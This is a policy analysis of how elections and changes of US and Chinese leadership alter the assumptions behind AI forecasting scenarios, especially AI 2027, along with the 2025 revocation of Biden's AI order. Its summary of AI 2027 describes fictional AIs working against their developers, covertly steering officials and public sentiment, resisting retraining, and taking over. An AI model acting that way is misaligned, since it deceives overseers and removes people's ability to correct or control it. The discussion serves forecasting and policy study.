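# Political change and AI policy: how changes of government alter the assumptions in AI scenarios

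## What AI scenarios assume about governments

An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence and the responses to it might develop. Research groups and think tanks write scenarios to predict, to explore or to recommend. Most of the detail concerns technology, such as how fast models improve, when AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and how many chips a company can buy. But governments act in nearly all scenarios. For example, a president restricts chip exports, a legislature requires safety tests, or two rival states sign an agreement. To write such a step, an author must assume something about who governs, what those people want, what powers they have or how long their policies last. An election, a resignation or a removal from office can make several of these political assumptions false in one day.

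### Kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) distinguishes scenarios about what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a chosen target. AI scenarios include all three types.

The best-known predictive scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI companies use AI systems to automate their own research in 2027, which sets off a rapid rise in AI capability called an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo described the story as the group's "best guess" in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is exploratory and describes its five scenarios as "not predictive". In one of them, progress stalls by 2026 for lack of training data. *AI 2040* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI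 2027*, is prescriptive and describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The effect of a wrong political assumption depends on the type of scenario. In a predictive scenario, it is a forecasting error. In a set of exploratory scenarios, assuming the same government throughout without examining that assumption means the set covers a narrower range of futures than readers think. A plan should be judged by whether a government that could realistically hold power would adopt it and whether the next one would keep it. Some scenarios combine these types. The AI Futures Project recommends a plan but also makes a small prediction by calling it "plausible enough to aim for".

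Each of these describes a series of events, whereas a probability forecast gives the chance of one defined event by one date. The chance that the whole series happens falls with each event added. If ten events each have a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all ten is about 35%. So an author can sincerely offer a scenario as the best single guess and still expect it to go wrong somewhere, quite possibly at an election.

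### Five kinds of political assumption

- Who decides: the same US president is in office when AI systems begin to automate AI research.
- What they want: leaders in Washington see AI mainly as a race with China.
- What powers they hold: a president can order private companies to stop training a model.
- How long their policies last: an inspection agreement signed in 2029 is still running in 2039.
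- How rival states respond: Beijing answers an American national AI project with one of its own.

An author who fills in the second item from speeches and party platforms can name the right president and still get the policy wrong. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives examples. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was leaving the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back, and Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. These are three hand-picked reversals, so they don't show how often stated aims fail.

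Scenario writers most easily leave unstated which powers each part of government holds, because "the government" sounds like a single actor. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". Congress controls laws and money, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, and states influence energy and construction.

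Scenario authors can also leave politics out on purpose. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that might shape AI, including the result of the 2024 US presidential election. It cut the list to nine, treated each as a yes-or-no question, and sorted the 512 possible combinations into groups. It left out the election, which it classed as an "upstream" driver that would act through export controls, the release of open models and the likelihood of a US–China race. The nine factors included rivalry between the two countries and a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries and regions.

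There is a case for leaving elections out, since counting both an election and its effects would count the same thing twice. However, the centre also wanted its nine factors to be as independent of one another as possible, and an election can change several of them at once. The omission does little harm in scenarios without probabilities, but anyone who assigned probabilities to the nine factors would have to account for elections.

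### How easily a successor can undo a policy

How long a policy lasts depends partly on its legal form. Before the 2024 election, Brookings counted 298 AI-related bills introduced in Congress since 2017, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The White House had instead made AI policy by executive action, and Brookings judged that policy "particularly vulnerable" to a change of president.

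Lawmaking is slow because a bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Under the Senate practice called the filibuster, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote, though certain budget bills are exempt. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the vote in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes.

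The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 show how high these bars are. Democrats will hold at least 54 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to CBS News figures cited in Freedom Bunker's *Thune Tells Democrats "Republicans Are Ready To Work With You"* (2026). Two more states were still counting votes on 10 November. If Democrats won both, they would have 56 seats, four short of 60 and eleven short of 67.

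The 60-vote threshold is also a political assumption, because a simple majority of senators can abolish it. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported in August that President Trump wanted to do so. The Republican leader, John Thune, resisted, and the rule was still in place in late November, according to Cole in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* (2026). But individual senators change their positions. Cole notes that the Democrat John Fetterman called for scrapping the rule in his 2022 campaign and now defends it, while the Republican Dave McCormick, who once firmly supported the rule, is now conditionally open to ending it.

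Preemption is the overriding of state laws by federal law on the same subject. Without it, states such as California and New York can keep regulating AI companies no matter who is president. A president generally cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, because preemption requires a statute or an agency rule based on one. Like most bills, a preemption bill needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate.

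The table ranks the main instruments of US policy, roughly from the easiest for a successor to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can reverse it | Steps | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | The president, or any company that signed | Withdraw, or stop complying | At once |
| Executive order | The president alone | Sign a new order | Same day |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress with the president | New rulemaking, or a resolution of disapproval | Often a year or more; months for a recent rule |
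| Spending decision | Congress with the president | Omit the money from the next budget, or cancel it by law | Usually within a year |
| Statute | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Pass a new statute | Months to years, if ever |
| Ratified treaty | In practice, the president | Give notice under the treaty's terms | Often six months to a year |

A policy that is easy to undo may still survive a change of government. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI developers. Brookings thought a deregulating successor might well favour such commitments because they were not legally binding.

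Executive orders, the president's written instructions to federal agencies, do not expire when a president leaves office, but those on partisan questions can be very short-lived. In *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), the Congressional Research Service traces one rule about what federal contractors must tell employees about union membership. The elder Bush introduced it in April 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, the younger Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Obama reversed the younger Bush in January 2009. Going by the dates in Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), each new president acted within 28 days of taking office. The Clinton and younger Bush policies each lasted about eight years. Whether an order like this survives depends almost entirely on the next president's party.

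Other orders last longer. Clinton's 1993 order on how agencies weigh the costs and benefits of rules stayed in force, with amendments, under his next two successors. Congress can also write an order's terms into a statute, as Richards describes for sanctions on Russia, and a president then has to follow the statute's procedure to lift them. Brookings notes that Congress codified the American AI Initiative, which Trump had created by order in his first term. An order can also remain in force without achieving its purpose. In his first week in office, Obama ordered steps to close the Guantánamo Bay prison, and it was still open in 2024.

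Agency rules, the binding regulations that departments issue under a statute, take more work to remove. An agency generally has to propose the repeal in public, take comments, publish a final version and wait 30 days. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that courts examine a repeal as closely as they would a new rule. The agency must give "good reasons", address earlier findings that conflict with the repeal, and consider people who relied on the old rule. A new administration can briefly delay rules. In January 2017, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency postponed 30 rules for 60 days without taking comments (Congressional Research Service, *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking*, 2025).

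Two shortcuts for cancelling rules matter for AI. The first, the Congressional Review Act, lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majority in both chambers, with no filibuster, if the president signs. Congress normally has 60 legislative days to act, but The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* explains that the clock restarts if the session ends before then. A new Congress can therefore cancel rules from the last months of the old administration. Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act during the Trump administrations* counts 16 rules repealed this way during Trump's first presidency. *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists an environmental rule published in September 2024 and cancelled by June 2025. The agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a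 later law authorises it, which makes cancellation harder to reverse than ordinary repeal.

The other shortcut is an exemption for rules on military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, which need no public comment and may take effect on publication, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure. Although controls on AI chips are agency rules, a president can change them almost as fast as an executive order.

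Spending decisions come up for renewal every year, so they can lapse without anyone repealing them. Congress can oppose a president's order by refusing to fund it. Under a 1974 law, a president who wants to cancel money that Congress has approved can withhold it for 45 days of congressional session while asking Congress to agree.

A statute usually outlasts a change of government, but the new government may not enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Although the law had not changed, Trump told the Justice Department three days later not to enforce it for 75 days, and he then extended the delay repeatedly.

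Treaties fit the ranking badly because they are the hardest instrument to create but much easier to leave. Creating one requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each after six months' notice and without a vote of Congress. The Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to settle the question. Treaties survive elections mostly because of what the other side would do if one country left, and because of any statute Congress passed to carry them out.

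### The political calendar to January 2029

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Trump can still veto bills, issue executive orders and direct the agencies until his term ends. For those two years, neither party can pass a law without help from the other. The Congressional Review Act is of little use to Democrats, because Trump would have to sign the repeal of his own administration's rules. Congress can still investigate through its committees and bargain over funding.

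China's Communist Party is due to hold its next national congress in 2027, five years after the last one in October 2022. The delegates elect a Central Committee, which names the top leadership, including the general secretary. Xi Jinping has held that post since 2012. The National People's Congress normally fills government posts the following March.

The main events of *AI 2027* run from 2027 through 2029, a period that includes the US presidential election on 7 November 2028. Another new Congress will convene on 3 January 2029. A different president will almost certainly take office on 20 January, even if the same party wins, because the Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term. To keep a rule out of reach of the Congressional Review Act that winter, an agency would probably need to finish it by about the middle of 2028.

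### How a change of government reaches AI

A change of government affects AI most directly through chip export policy. The Commerce Department decides which chips and chip-making machines companies may sell abroad and to whom, and new appointees can change that policy within weeks. The effect on computing power in China comes later, as shipments start or stop. It also depends on other governments, because controls on chip-making equipment need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, as Brookings points out.

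Electricity and permitting move more slowly, and the federal government shares control over them with states and local utilities. They may also depend less on which party governs. Freedom Bunker reported that on 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73–25 to open debate on an overhaul of federal permitting, with 21 Democrats and one independent joining 51 Republicans. The vote was procedural, and the bill still needed a final vote.

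Testing requirements affect what a government knows about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers of advanced systems to share safety test results with the government. A president can also use procurement to influence companies that want federal customers, and contract rules can change quickly because they are exempt from public comment. A president can open or drop talks with Beijing without asking Congress, although a treaty would need the Senate's consent.

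A change of government has little immediate effect on private investment or existing hardware. Companies commit money to data centres years ahead, and installed chips keep running whoever is president. Trained models and researchers' existing knowledge also remain. A president who took office in January 2029 could change licences, tests and government purchases that spring, but would probably have little effect on American companies' total computing power before 2030.

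How much this lag matters depends on how fast AI advances. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that in *AI 2027* AI becomes so important that everything else "gets steamrolled by it". If an intelligence explosion takes months, a new chip policy comes too late, and the most important assumptions are about who holds office that year and what they can order at once. Over a decade, it matters more whether their successors keep the policy.

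## How AI 2027 and other scenarios treat elections

Most of *AI 2027* is about computing, but its outcome depends on a committee vote, a merger of company data centres and a US presidential election. Kokotajlo and colleagues follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The US president, the vice president and the Chinese general secretary are unnamed.

### The political plot to October 2027

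The government becomes directly involved in late 2026, when the Department of Defense begins contracting OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. The contract uses Other Transaction Authority, which lets a department make deals outside the ordinary procurement rules. AI 2027 says in a note that it specifies this mechanism for concreteness, with no confidence that it is the right one. This arrangement later becomes the legal basis for the government's control of the company.

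In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a model by January 2027, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research on algorithms. About 200 researchers, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. The officials come from the White House, the defence and energy departments, the AI Safety Institute and the federal cybersecurity agency, and none works for Congress. In February the company briefs the executive branch, which is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". Congress and the courts can't, according to a note in the scenario, because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. A staffer lists nationalisation among the president's options, but the president defers to advisers from the tech industry and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 soon afterwards.

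In July the trailing AI companies push for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because the president backs OpenBrain. The company's net approval rating with the public is minus 35%. In August the White House offers voters job training and unemployment insurance and tightens chip export controls. It also draws up plans to hand rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

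In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in which safety researchers warn that the newest model, Agent-4, appears to be working against the company. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds without any new law, by amending the defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

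AI 2027 splits into two endings when the committee decides whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, so either decision would have been reversed if two members of the majority had switched sides. Several members are government employees, so whoever appoints them could determine the outcome.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote, October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
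| Defense Production Act | Stays a contingency plan | President merges rivals' computing power into OpenBrain, November 2027 |
| Deal with China | President turns down a pause in November 2027; the AIs arrange a sham deal in 2029 | Treaty in July 2028 |
| 2028 US election | Not mentioned | Vice president wins |
| 2030 | AI kills nearly everyone | Chinese government falls; a US-dominated world government forms |

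### The 2028 campaign

The race ending of AI 2027 does not describe the 2028 election. By the middle of that year, officials almost always accept the recommendations of Agent-5, a misaligned successor to Agent-4, so who wins would presumably make little difference.

In the slowdown ending, the vice president is trailing badly in March, when many states hold their primaries. OpenBrain's net approval is around minus 20%, and most voters want AI development to stop. So he plays down the administration's record of promoting AI and campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence. His rivals take similar positions, and every candidate promises to help people who lose their jobs, be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, and pursue some mix of beating China and staying safe.

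By now the committee controls a model that could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Its members support different candidates, but none can get secret help because they can all read one another's AI logs. They agree to give both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because any member could expose an unequal arrangement.

In May the president announces superhuman AI, and the public gets a smaller version that has undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. The vice president accepts his party's nomination the same month, at least two months earlier than parties normally hold their conventions. The vice president's poll numbers rise sharply after the treaty with China in July. He is five points ahead by September and wins easily in November.

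AI 2027 describes this election as mostly fair. That is generous, since a model that quietly makes voters feel better about AI also helps the candidate whose administration backed it. The vice president's opponent argues that Congress should control the AIs instead of an unelected committee. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this.

### The missing midterms

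AI 2027 leaves out the 2026 midterm elections, although its chapter on late 2026 describes a 30% rise in the stock market, turmoil in the job market for junior programmers and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington. Readers can't tell which party controls the House or the Senate in 2027.

That gap affects the events of October 2027, when Congress subpoenas the administration. A congressional committee normally needs its majority's support to issue a subpoena, so either the opposition must control a chamber or members of the president's own party must have turned on him. In reality Democrats won both chambers and will chair the committees from January 2027, which makes the subpoenas more plausible than they were when AI 2027 was written.

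Hearings could also start nine months before the leak in AI 2027, and a worried researcher could take the memo to a committee chair instead of a newspaper. But committee chairs would still have to know what to ask for, and in the scenario every official who knows about Agent-2 works for the president.

Public unease also came early. *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) reported in December 2025 that voters were starting to voice doubts just as Trump prepared to promote AI through the election year. In the story, the first mass protest comes about a year later.

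### What the plot takes for granted about power

In AI 2027, the same president governs until the 2028 election, and his vice president succeeds him. In February 2027, the president's advisers talk him out of nationalisation. If he left office early, the vice president would inherit the contract and the committee but might choose different advisers.

A defeat for the vice president in November 2028 would change much more. The president and some of his allies sit on the committee, where the opposition's candidate has little support. For ten weeks they would control a superintelligence, knowing they were about to lose office. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the committee must eventually either give up its power or use AI to subvert democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible. The vice president's win in their scenario postpones that choice, whereas an opposition victory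 would force it before inauguration day.

Trump is still in office in November 2026, as the scenario assumes, but his administration's view of AI has changed. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About a year later, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were reconsidering that position because of a new frontier model.

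AI 2027 also assumes that the opposition can question the administration but not block it. Even if the opposition wins the midterms, this largely holds for stopping OpenBrain, because a law against training new models would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

Congress has more control over money. The federal budget year begins on 1 October, so the leak comes in the same month that new spending has to be in place. A hostile majority could refuse to fund the defence contract. Losing the contract would hardly slow OpenBrain down, since it earns $35 billion in 2026 and has investors. But an opposition that cut the funding to stop AI might also abolish the Oversight Committee, the one body able to vote for a slowdown, because the committee exists only as an amendment to that contract.

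Congress has a better chance of blocking the White House if it withholds things the president wants. The White House would probably need new money from Congress for the job training and unemployment insurance it offers in August 2027, and the opposition could demand safety tests in return. A note in AI 2027 lists overriding state legislation among the favours that the White House could do for OpenBrain. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that lawmakers refused to include such an override in the annual defence bill, despite pressure from the administration. According to Lawfare, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversary nations. That bill had only passed committee, but both events took place while Republicans controlled Congress, so AI 2027's picture of a Congress too deferential to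 act looks overstated.

The slowdown ending depends as much on the president's ability to merge the companies' computing power as on the committee's vote. OpenBrain spends October 2027 training a safer but weaker model and loses its lead over DeepCent. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. Without the merger, OpenBrain might never regain the lead, and the committee would come under heavy pressure to bring Agent-4 back.

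Kokotajlo and colleagues write that taking data centres from unwilling chief executives would be a "huge political and legal nightmare". In their story the executives agree, accept token payments and get places in the merged project. If one of them sued instead and won a temporary court order, that company's chips could be unavailable to the project for months. DeepCent was only two months behind in September, so even a short delay could decide who leads. A similar suit succeeded in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Most of the Defense Production Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and any renewal in 2027 or 2028 would have to pass a Congress that Democrats control.

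In AI 2027, China's leadership is stable until 2030, when AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress protests and help to overthrow it. The general secretary appears to be the same man until then. He commits to a national AI project in mid-2026, and in the race ending he offers large concessions in November 2027 in exchange for a pause. Xi Jinping still holds the post, but the scenario leaves out the party congress due in 2027, which would meet in October if it followed past practice.

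A new Chinese leader would make little difference to the race ending, where Washington rejects the offer anyway, unless he chose to attack Taiwan. In the slowdown ending, he might refuse a treaty that required China to replace its AI chips, for fear of looking weak in his first year. Without the treaty, the vice president would lose the main reason for his recovery in the polls. AI 2027 also credits the recovery to greater openness and a slower arms build-up, but he could easily be behind going into the November election, and the change of leader in China could then decide the result.

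The plot includes no Senate vote on the treaty. If the president submitted it as a formal treaty and all 100 senators voted, he would need 67 votes. Republicans will hold at most 46 seats, so at least 21 Democrats would have to agree in the middle of a presidential campaign. He could avoid the vote by signing an executive agreement, which a later president could normally cancel on their own.

But cancelling this treaty would be hard, because both countries replace their chips with hardware that can run only a jointly designed AI. That AI puts enforcing the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. This makes the policy very durable, but it also takes the decision away from every future government and its voters.

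### Two other designs

The AI Futures Project has also written a scenario about several AIs competing with one another. The scenario assumes a somewhat more competent US government but does not change who runs it. Greater competence could make a large difference. In *AI 2027*, a more competent government might have secured Agent-2 before the theft. It might also have learned of the safety team's doubts from its own officials inside the project, a few weeks before the newspapers did.

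Yet government competence is also a political assumption, because elections can reduce it. A new president fills about 4,000 posts, and the new appointees have to learn what their predecessors knew. An author who assumes a capable government in 2027 has to decide whether it will still be capable in spring 2029.

The Centre for Future Generations states baseline assumptions for each of its five branches, so a reader can see what a branch depends on and dispute one assumption without rejecting the rest. In *AI 2027*, the reader has to gather this information from the narrative and more than 100 notes.

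Fixed baselines can't easily represent a change of course. Halfway through a branch, a new president might end the rivalry with China or abandon the binding safety agreement, two of the centre's nine factors. If only those two factors could change value in January 2029, the number of combinations would rise from 512 to 2,048. If all nine could change, there would be 262,144. A small team has to leave out most of these, but it could write one branch in which a government reverses its predecessor's policy.

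### Whether fast timelines make elections irrelevant

The main defence of giving politics little space in these scenarios is that AI will advance faster than elections can change the government. In the race ending, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December, and no federal general election falls in those nine months. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) made a similar point about the real world, saying that the most optimistic analysts expected artificial general intelligence in late 2027 or 2028, while Trump would still be president.

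If those dates are right, the 2028 election probably comes too late. But voters already chose the president in 2024, and the midterms chose the Congress that will sit throughout 2027. A fast timeline doesn't justify leaving out the midterms, which fall four months before the superhuman coder and eleven months before the leak on the story's dates.

The defence also relies on dates that Kokotajlo and colleagues are unsure about. In notes added later, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. If the coder arrives then, the president who has to deal with the leaked memo will have taken office in January 2029.

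AI 2027 also considers it plausible that the progress it describes for 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. At five times the speed, it would take about ten weeks, and no election would interfere. At a fifth of the speed, it would last until the end of 2031, a period that includes the 2028 presidential election and the 2030 midterms. Within this range, elections could therefore come too late to affect the outcome, or there could be two chances to change it.

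*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an essay arguing for political action, takes the slower case seriously. It predicts that every candidate in the general election will talk cautiously about AI because voters will want to hear that. The real choice would therefore come in the primaries, which will be open in both parties. Supporters of a slowdown would have until the end of 2027 to find a candidate who is sincerely cautious about AI, or to persuade one to be.

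The campaign in *AI 2027* fits the first half of this argument, since all the candidates promise roughly the same things. *AI 2027* says little about the primaries. In December 2025, Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reported that a Republican operative was looking for a candidate to outflank Vance in the 2028 primary by campaigning against AI. The scenario's vice president prevents such a challenge by becoming cautious himself. Semafor's columnist doubted that Vance was independent enough of Trump to do the same.

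The essay is weaker on why a new president would change policy. It cites public anger over job losses, worries about software security, and fear among security agencies and the president's advisers that AI could escape control. All of these could also lead a sitting president to change policy, as the Platformer report suggests. If they do, the change could come well before January 2029, and the election would matter less than the essay claims. Its argument is strongest if pressure builds slowly and the current administration resists it.

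### Friction and turnover

Friedman's objection to *AI 2040*, that the United States isn't a single executive machine, applies only partly to *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the Pentagon's procurement process slows its work with OpenBrain, the White House can't remove a chief executive whose staff support him, and new medicines wait for the drug regulator's approval.

Institutions cause less delay in AI 2027 when the plot has to move quickly. Most OpenBrain employees get security clearances within about two months. The president merges five companies' projects into OpenBrain within weeks, and factories begin converting to treaty-compliant chips the month after the deal. AI 2027 attributes this speed to expedited paperwork, cooperative executives and superintelligent AIs directing the factories. The last explanation depends on the technical forecast, but the first two are assumptions about how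 officials and executives behave, and faster AI doesn't make those assumptions more reliable.

More friction would slow the scenario down without clearly making it less dangerous. In the race ending, a military that took two years to approve Agent-5 might have time to discover that the model was misaligned. In the slowdown ending, the same delays could hold up the merger and let DeepCent take the lead with a misaligned model of its own.

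AI 2027 includes almost no turnover of personnel. Apart from the election itself, the only notable departures are OpenBrain employees who fail their security checks or sympathise with the AI safety movement. No cabinet secretary resigns, and no official who understands the memo leaves for a private job before the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises and invited readers to write their own branches. In one branch that would be easy to try, the White House would appoint two different officials to the new committee before the October vote.

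## The 2025 change of US president and the AI rules it reversed

Donald Trump revoked the main American policy on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July. Several research groups published forecasts of how a Trump presidency would change AI policy, and these can now be checked against nearly two years of events.

### What Biden's order required

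Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gives federal agencies tasks and deadlines. The main duty on private companies comes from section 4.2, which relies on the Defense Production Act, the law that the president uses in *AI 2027* to merge rival data centres.

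Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it meant to. Each company had to report:

- its training runs, current and planned, and how it protected them from intruders
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done about them.

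The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security. Its examples of such threats were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company can't check most of these criteria before it has trained the model, so the order provisionally applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

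Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it sat in one data centre, had very fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about a month.

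No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. The order did not require a licence, set a standard that models had to pass, or let the government stop a release, so a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model.

The order also required Commerce to propose rules that would make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines on generative AI, secure software and red-team testing. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

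### Revocation and replacement

Trump rescinded Biden's AI order less than 15 months after it was issued. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which is Executive Order 14148, lists it as item "ggg", between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but doesn't mention AI. By Trump's own count, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he rescinded 78 orders and memoranda that day.

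Revoking an order doesn't undo work that agencies have already finished. NIST's 270-day deadline was 26 July 2024, and its guidelines were already public. So Trump also told his domestic and economic policy advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. He gave his national security adviser 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda, including one from October 2024 on AI in the military and intelligence agencies.

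The reporting duty, by contrast, depended on continuing instructions. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. A final rule would have stayed in force after 20 January, although the new administration or Congress could have removed it later.

The replacement, Executive Order 14179, came three days later. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order's stated policy is to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and it gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

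The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and promote American AI abroad. It calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

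Other parts of the plan would have fitted easily into Biden's order. They include testing frontier models for national security risks, research on controlling AI systems, and stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The plan is not binding by itself, but on the same day Trump signed three executive orders, on permits for data centres, exports of American AI systems, and "woke AI" in government.

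The table sorts the main inherited measures by what the new administration did with them. It leaves out chip rules.

| Outcome | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked | Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Rewritten | Instructions to agencies on using and buying AI | New versions in April 2025 kept chief AI officers and lists of AI uses |
| Rewritten | Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure | Trump replaced it in July 2025 and kept the use of federal land for data centres |
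| Rewritten | NIST's guidance on AI risk | The Action Plan ordered changes to its content |
| Renamed | US AI Safety Institute | New names in 2025 and 2026 |
| Kept | Companies' voluntary safety commitments of 2023 | Trump did not cancel them |
| Kept | Pilot programme giving researchers computing power | The Action Plan backed it |

In June 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* listed agencies' approach to AI governance and the use of federal land among the activities that had carried over from the Biden administration. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Biden's infrastructure order lasted until July, six months longer than his safety order. Trump also wanted data centres, so he had less reason to revoke the infrastructure order quickly.

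A scenario author who assumed that a new president would scrap all of his predecessor's AI policy would therefore have correctly predicted the end of the only binding duty on frontier developers, but much of the rest survived.

### One institute under three names

Revoking Biden's order did not close the US AI Safety Institute, since the order never mentions it. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside NIST in November 2023 to help carry out NIST's work on AI.

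The institute's job was to develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki page, reports that it had an initial budget of $10 million, that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was appointed in February 2024, and that its consortium had more than 280 organisations by that December. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Kelly left in February 2025, and the institute kept its name for another four months.

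On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called the change a sharp departure from Biden's policy, but FedScoop described the renamed institute's main role as "more or less the same".

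The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name for the US AI Safety Institute, would still write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security. It was also told to focus on foreign AI systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its mandate asked it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, a narrower list than the one in Biden's order, which had also included evasion of human control.

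Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed the attention to security and model testing, and asked Congress to give the centre enough money and authority. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the centre, and in September 2025 both described security flaws that its testers had helped them find.

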